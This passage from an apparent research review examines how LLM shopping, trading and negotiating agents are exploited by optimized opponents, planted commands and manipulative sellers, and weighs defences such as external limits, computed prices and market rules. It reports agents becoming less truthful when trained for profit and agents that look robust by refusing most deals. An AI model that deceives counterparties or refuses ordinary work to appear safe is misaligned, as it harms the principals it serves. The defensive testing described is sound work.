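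Paleka and colleagues counted a model as failing if a trader could exploit inconsistencies in its forecasts for a guaranteed profit of one cent or more. OpenAI's o1-mini failed on 58% of pairs consisting of a prediction market question and its negation, with an average profit of seven cents, and on 56% of pairs that worded the same question differently. The models all date from 2024, and no trading took place.

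Unlike the other measures, this one requires neither a fair price nor a trained opponent, because the profit is certain whatever happens. But it detects only inconsistency, and a consistent model can still be badly wrong. For example, a forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes several of the checks. Correcting GPT-4o-mini's forecasts for one kind of contradiction did not reliably reduce other kinds.

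Paleka and colleagues suggest extending the idea from forecasts to decisions. For example, if a shopping agent would pay $5 to swap product A for B, $5 to swap B for C and $5 to swap C for A, a seller could leave it with the product it started with and $15 less. Testing shopping agents for such cycles would take little effort.

### Agents that look safe because they refuse

A robustness score based only on how much an agent's earnings drop against an optimized opponent can favor an agent that rejects most deals. Suppose one agent earns its principal $20 against ordinary opponents and $12 against an optimized one, while another earns $5 against both because it rejects nearly everything. The second agent would score better because its earnings don't drop, even though its principal is worse off in either market.

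Frequent refusal doesn't show that an agent is cautious. In a version of *TERMS-Bench* that counts business costs, GPT-4o-mini walked away from 66% of negotiations, and about a third of the deals it closed lost money. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) similarly warns that players of the board game Diplomacy could seem hard to exploit without being good at the game, if they all made prearranged moves and united against anyone who deviated.

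### How many games are enough?

Averages over 20 games per condition can be very uncertain. Wang and colleagues label their confidence intervals as covering the increase in the opponent's profit, but the intervals are centered on the profit after the search. For GPT-5.2, the interval runs from 25.28 to 52.92. The profit before the search was 20.25, which is below the entire interval, so the search almost certainly raised the opponent's profit, perhaps by as little as 5 points or by more than 30.

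Interactions are much harder to measure than single losses because they combine the errors of four averages. In the invented channel example, suppose results vary from game to game with a standard deviation of $10 and the tester plays 400 games per condition. The $8 loss then has a margin of error of about $1.40, which is small enough. The $1 interaction has a margin of about $2, so the true interaction could easily be zero. Reducing that margin to 50 cents would take over 6,000 games per condition.

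Poker researchers have the most experience with this problem, since one lucky hand can outweigh a small difference in skill. *PokerSkill* (2026) reports that running a leading language model costs $70 to $300 per 1,000 hands, so an evaluation of 150,000 hands would cost $10,500 to $45,000. It gets the same precision from 5,000 hands with AIVAT, a method that estimates how much of each result came from luck and subtracts it. The reduction varies with the setup. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) report needing a tenth as many hands rather than a thirtieth. *Game Arena* (2026) uses the simpler method of dealing the same cards twice with the players' seats exchanged.

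Bargaining tests can borrow the simpler method. If every condition uses the same list of costs, values and opening players, and the agent plays both buyer and seller, much of the luck cancels out. Testers should also not stop as soon as a result looks significant, because doing so produces too many false alarms. *AV-AIVAT* (2026) combines the poker method with a stopping rule that stays valid however often testers check the results.

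### Changes in the prompt

A search for ways to exploit one version of an agent may find a weakness in its prompt rather than in its model. Piche and colleagues found that models behaved differently depending on the required answer format. An attempt to reproduce an earlier negotiation benchmark found that results can depend on the choice of model and the surrounding software. Albayaydh and Zhao cite this finding as their reason for testing two models.

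The tester can search for an opponent using one wording of the agent's prompt, then measure the agent's loss against that opponent under several other wordings. This makes the test more realistic, because a seller who rents the same model as its customers will not know each customer's exact instructions. If the loss persists when the wording changes, one round of practice may work on all of the seller's customers, whereas if it disappears, the seller would need to practice on each customer separately.

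### Markets without a visible fair price

Outside a laboratory, the tester rarely knows what an item cost the seller. Ordinary online shops also have no formula for what the price would have been without interference. Even on blockchain exchanges, which have such a formula, dashboards of losses from sandwich attacks contained large errors.

Some mistakes can be identified without knowing the seller's cost, such as paying more than the principal's stated value or buying the more expensive of two identical listings on the same page. To detect others, a tester could send matched requests to the same sellers in random order, some from the agent under test and some from a different model or a person. If the agent is consistently charged more, sellers may have learned to exploit it, or it may bargain worse. Repeating the comparison with sellers who have never dealt with that kind of agent would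 help distinguish between these explanations. However, the purchases have to be real, and a seller who recognizes the test can behave well until it is over.

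## What protects an agent, and at what cost

A principal whose agent keeps overpaying can restrict what the agent may do, let another program set its prices, teach it to bargain better, or send it to a market with different rules. With any of these, the principal may also miss some good deals with honest counterparties.

### Limits enforced outside the model

An external limit is ordinary code that checks each of the agent's actions before it takes effect. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026), which describes a trading agent for prediction markets, gives a typical set of limits. The code caps the size of each trade, the total of all open positions and the amount at stake on any one event. It also closes positions that lose more than a set fraction of their cost, and blocks new ones once the account has fallen too far below its peak. The paper keeps these rules out of the prompt because earlier work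 found that models don't reliably follow written risk guidance.

In *Execution Is the New Attack Surface*, Borjigin, Stadnyk and colleagues (2026), several of whom work for the firm True Trading, propose a more flexible version called survivability-aware execution. Their code can shrink an order as well as allow or block it. It calculates each limit as

limit = default × market factor × account factor × trust factor

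The factors fall in volatile markets, after losses, and when the software that proposed the trade comes from a doubtful source. In one example, an agent asks to trade with five times its own money and to accept a price up to 0.8% worse than expected. The code limits it to its own money, reduces the 0.8% to 0.3%, and makes it wait two minutes before its next order.

The researchers replayed Bitcoin and Ether futures prices from September to December 2025 and added scripted attempts to exceed the trader's permissions:

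| Protection | Largest fall from peak | Attack attempts that got through | Legitimate orders blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 100% | 0% |
| Fixed limits | 11.8% | 88.5% | 1.1% |
| Limits that tighten with conditions | 3.3% | 76.0% | 0% |
| The same, plus trust and other checks | 3.2% | 72.8% | 0% |

Fixed limits alone produced most of the improvement. Most attacks still got through, but they did much less damage. Trades outside the trader's permissions made up 65% of measured losses without protection and 2% with all the checks.

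The 3.2% figure is doubtful, because the largest fall cannot be smaller than the total loss, and the reported average returns imply a total loss of 14% to 18% over the roughly 8,700 steps in the period. The zeros in the last column also understate how often the code interfered with orders, because an order that it only shrinks does not count as blocked. The replayed strategy lost money with or without protection, so smaller trades reduced its losses, but they would also have reduced the gains of a profitable strategy. The attackers did not adapt to the limits, and the strategy was apparently a set of rules rather than a language model.

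Strict rules do not always cost money. Over six months of live trading by language model agents, Barton and colleagues found that a pair of preset exit orders, one at a fixed gain and one at a fixed loss, beat every discretionary exit policy they measured. In the simulated market with 400 agents described earlier, Wang and Saxena found that hard limits and preset emergency actions removed the crashes the agents had caused or amplified. However, an opponent who guesses a fixed exit price knows when the agent will sell.

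A limit also has to measure the risk it is meant to control. In *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs*, Wang and Saxena (2026) examined 26 systems that let language models trade options, contracts that give the right to buy or sell shares at a set price. In one common position, the trader sells one option and buys another as insurance, receiving $100 up front and risking a loss of at most $400. If misleading market commentary leads the agent to drop the insurance, the agent can lose $9,900. A cap on the number of contracts would allow the trade with or without the insurance. Of the 22 systems that could place orders, ten enforced some limit outside the model before a trade, and only four enforced a maximum possible loss.

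None of these limits stops a seller from overcharging within them. Suppose an item is worth $100 to the principal and another shop sells it for $70. If the agent pays $99, the principal overpays by $29. A cap of $100 doesn't prevent this, and neither does a loss limit, because the item is worth more than the agent paid.

A cap tied to other sellers' prices would work better. If the agent may pay at most 10% more than the lowest comparable offer, it has to stop at $77. But the agent needs time to collect offers, and it may reject an honest seller whose product costs more because it is better. A fake listing at $40 would also block every honest seller.

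When there is nothing to compare, the principal can only lower the fixed cap. A cap of $80 saves $19 if a seller who would have charged $99 comes down to $80, but it costs $10 if an honest seller cannot go below $90. If the lower cap affects only these two kinds of seller, it pays off when there is more than about one seller who comes down for every two who cannot.

Restricted spending approvals are cheaper. A wallet can approve only the amount of a trade and revoke any remainder before the transaction ends. An honest exchange loses nothing, and the principal pays at most a slightly higher network fee. This rule would have saved jaredfromsubway, but it does not prevent overcharging.

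### Prices computed by a separate program

Another option is to let a program choose the prices and use the language model only to read and write messages. Bergemann and colleagues cite earlier systems of this kind, including bargaining software from 2018 and Meta's 2022 agent for the board game Diplomacy. Meta's agent paired a language model with a planning module and reached human-level play.

Nguyen, Wang and Bras (2026), in *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation*, designed such a program for freight brokers, who hire carriers to move loads and want to pay them as little as possible. Without changes to the target during the negotiation, the broker's offer in round t is

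offer = minimum + (t / T)^(1/β) × (target − minimum)

Here T is the last round, and β is 3 divided by the percentage gap between the minimum and the target. If the target is 1% above the minimum, β is 3, and halfway through the negotiation the broker has moved 79% of the way to its target. If the target is 7.5% above the minimum, β is 0.4 and the broker has moved only 18% of the way. The broker therefore concedes more slowly when there is more to gain.

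The formula uses the carrier's price but not the text of its messages, so pleas, lies and planted commands cannot change the broker's offers. But a message could still mislead the model that extracts the price, as it could in CaMeL.

The researchers compared the formula with gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model that set its own prices, against the same five kinds of scripted carrier. Savings are the share of the range between the lowest and highest acceptable rates that the broker kept:

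| | Formula | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed | 64.4% | 69.6% |
| Savings in completed deals | 69.0% | 64.2% |
| Deals with carriers who barely concede | 4.4% | 32.9% |
| Deals with carriers who open very high | 24.4% | 60.9% |

Multiplying the first two rows gives an average saving of about 44% of the range for each, counting failed deals as zero. The formula got better prices but lost most of the deals with stubborn carriers. In a real market, some of those carriers might simply have high costs.

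None of the carriers had studied the formula. A carrier that had studied it would wait, because the broker's offers rise to the target by the last round whatever the carrier does. The target in these tests was the midpoint of the range, so the broker would save 50% instead of 69%, ignoring changes to the target during the negotiation. That is a substantial reduction, but the formula prevents a larger one. By contrast, the optimized opponents in *Profit is the Red Team* left all six language models with a loss on average.

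A simpler schedule has no such protection. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* tested a method in which the buyer's offers rise in equal steps from half its budget to all of it. A seller who knows this can wait for the whole budget. Six models using the schedule to buy a single product from DeepSeek-v3.2 also closed only 36% of their deals, compared with 96% when they chose their own prices. With the schedule, the rate ranged from 5% for gpt-oss-120b to 77% for Gemini-3-Flash, so the language model still had a large effect.

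*Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) offers stronger evidence for computed prices. It simulated a freight market in which shippers and carriers each negotiated with several partners at once, and a matching procedure then decided which deals went ahead. Nine open-weight language models with 1 to 72 billion parameters competed against bargaining programs. Against the two strongest programs, the models did significantly worse in 32 of 36 comparisons and significantly better in none. One program searched for the price with the highest expected value, and the other had learned to imitate a stronger strategy.

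The language models were much weaker than the leading ones of late 2026, and one failed mainly because it ran too slowly on the researchers' single-GPU workstation. Nobody had optimized the programs against particular models.

Some of the programs also failed badly outside the conditions they were built for. One that had trained only in one-to-one negotiations found a partner 62% of the time as a carrier in a balanced market, but only 16% when shippers were scarce and it had to compete for them. A principal who hands pricing to a program therefore needs to test it in the market where it will trade.

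### Feedback and fine-tuning

A principal can also try to improve the model's own bargaining. *MERIT Feedback*, first released in February 2026, introduced AgoraBench, a set of nine simulated markets. They include monopolies, sales with installment plans and sellers with bad reputations, and in all but the simplest market either side may lie. The study scores a buyer with a measure called MERIT:

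MERIT = 1.01 × CS + 0.88 × NP + 1.10 × AR

CS is the buyer's share of the surplus. NP is the price drop from the seller's opening offer, as a fraction of the gap between that offer and the seller's cost. AR is how closely the product matches what the buyer wanted. The weights come from a survey of 180 people who compared pairs of negotiations. MERIT predicted their preferences better than profit did, scoring 0.80 to profit's 0.68, where guessing would score 0.5.

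MERIT is less useful for detecting exploitation. For example, a buyer might find exactly the product it wanted, which is worth $100 to it and costs the seller $60. If the seller opens at $110, buying at $70 scores 2.57 and buying at $99 scores 1.32. A buyer that pays $99 loses nearly all the surplus but still gets about half the score of one that pays $70, mostly for finding the right product.

With MERIT in the prompt as guidance, the agents estimated the seller's cost and calculated what different prices would be worth. Across six models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the average score against DeepSeek-v3.2 rose from 1.58 to 1.75 for single products, and from 1.54 to 1.79 when the buyer could choose among several. In the $100 example, the first gain equals paying about $4 less. The share of completed deals stayed the same for single products and rose from 92% to 96% when there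 were several to choose from.

Fine-tuning gpt-oss-20b on negotiations that people had preferred also raised its score with several products from 0.99 to 1.46, and the share of deals it closed from 65% to 93%. With a single product, its score barely changed. The training examples featured GPT and Gemini models in one kind of market, while the test used a DeepSeek seller in all nine kinds.

The fine-tuned buyer had therefore learned something that worked on an unfamiliar seller. Nobody then trained a seller against the improved buyer, so the gains might not hold against an opponent that optimizes against it. The trained Qwen buyers described earlier give reason for doubt, because they gave up far more to a seller trained against them than to GPT-5.1. A fair test would give a new seller the same amount of training against the original and the improved buyer, then compare how much it takes from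 each.

Better bargaining can also hurt honest sellers. The experiments with Qwen models showed that training agents for profit can make them less truthful, and that holding out for low prices can lose them some deals.

### Rules about when offers arrive

Market rules can protect an agent from some of its weaknesses without changing the agent. In Microsoft's simulated market, many agents accepted the first proposal they received. A marketplace could hold all proposals for five minutes and then show them together in random order. A restaurant that charges $18 would then gain nothing by answering before one that charges $10.

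An agent that waits to collect several proposals and then reads them in random order might still choose badly. Shuffling would not remove a preference for the top of the list, though no seller could count on being there. Waiting does little harm when the agent is buying a sofa, but the last seat on a flight may sell in the meantime. Collecting more proposals could even lead to worse choices. In Microsoft's experiment, most agents made worse purchases when they had more businesses to choose from.

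Sealed offers, which neither side can see until both have committed, would remove the advantage of opening with an extreme price. In AgoraBench, three buyer models paid $5 to $15 more on average when the seller of a camera opened at $550 instead of $520. Two of them paid less when the buyer made the first offer, but the third paid more.

However, sealed offers give the two sides no chance to adjust, so they can miss a deal that would have suited both. In repeated sales, the offers also reveal what the buyer will pay. The rules work only if agents follow the intended strategies, and Albayaydh and Zhao's auctions showed that agents may not follow them exactly.

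Like private routing and randomized timing, batching can protect blockchain traders. If an exchange executes all the orders in a batch at one price, a sandwich attacker gains nothing.

### Identity, reputation and hidden budgets

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a set of proposals mainly from Google DeepMind, suggests giving agents persistent digital identities and signed records of their past behavior. For example, a marketplace might certify that a seller has completed a thousand sales. A buyer's agent could check the signature, and a regulator could revoke the certificate if the seller cheated.

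A record of each seller's past sales could deter sellers from lying about quality or failing to deliver. It would do less to prevent overcharging, since a seller who always charges $99 for a $70 item also builds up a long record of completed sales. New sellers with no record would find it harder to compete. A cheat could start again under a new name unless the market linked each identity to a real person, for instance with an iris scan, which many honest users might refuse.

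The proposals rely on zero-knowledge proofs to hide budgets. These are a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A buyer's agent could prove that it can afford a product without disclosing its total budget. But the agent should do this only for a price it has already agreed to, because a seller that can ask for proof of $80, then $90, then $100 will soon find the limit.

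*Virtual Agent Economies* also proposes auctions for shared resources, such as computing time, in which every user starts with the same amount of a special currency. Rich users could not use their wealth to outbid others, but Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a more capable agent might still bid more effectively.

To combat fraud, the paper suggests using monitoring software to flag suspicious activity, a second automated system to place temporary holds on transactions, and people to review the hardest cases. False alarms would delay honest sales. The $99 purchase would probably raise no alarm, because both sides agreed to it and the goods arrived. The paper does not test any of these ideas and recommends small supervised trials first.

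### A neutral mediator

Two parties can also ask a mediator to improve their deal. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* tested this in January 2026 with 344 people, who negotiated in pairs over the sale of a web domain. In half of the experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 interviewed the buyer and seller separately after they reached an agreement. It then proposed a revision, which took effect only if both accepted.

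Settling the price first encourages openness. A buyer who urgently needs the domain should hide this during price negotiations, because a seller who knew could demand more. Once the price is settled, the buyer can tell the mediator about the deadline, and the mediator can add a quick transfer to the agreement.

Both sides accepted the revision in 65 of 75 pairs. Average satisfaction with the final agreement was 5.64 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.90 among people who had no mediator, and fairness ratings were also higher. The paper cites a study of older software in which only 21 of 163 pairs with an inefficient agreement improved it afterwards.

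Some of the extra satisfaction may have come from the attention of being interviewed, since the other group had no interview. The researchers also did not calculate what the final agreements were worth to each side. The negotiators were people rather than language model agents, and none of them had optimized against the other side.

The mediator offered almost no protection against a bad price. Its proposal kept the agreed price in 73 of the 75 pairs and lowered it in the other two. It improved the deals by adding terms that the negotiators had rarely included, such as payment dates, help with the transfer and written guarantees. These terms may have made buyers who had overpaid feel better about the deal.

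Letting the mediator set the price would again give both sides a reason to lie. If a buyer values an item at $100, the seller's cost is $60, and both report truthfully, splitting the difference gives a price of $80. If the buyer instead claims a limit of $70, the price falls to $65. If the seller also claims a cost of $90, the mediator will wrongly conclude that no deal is possible.
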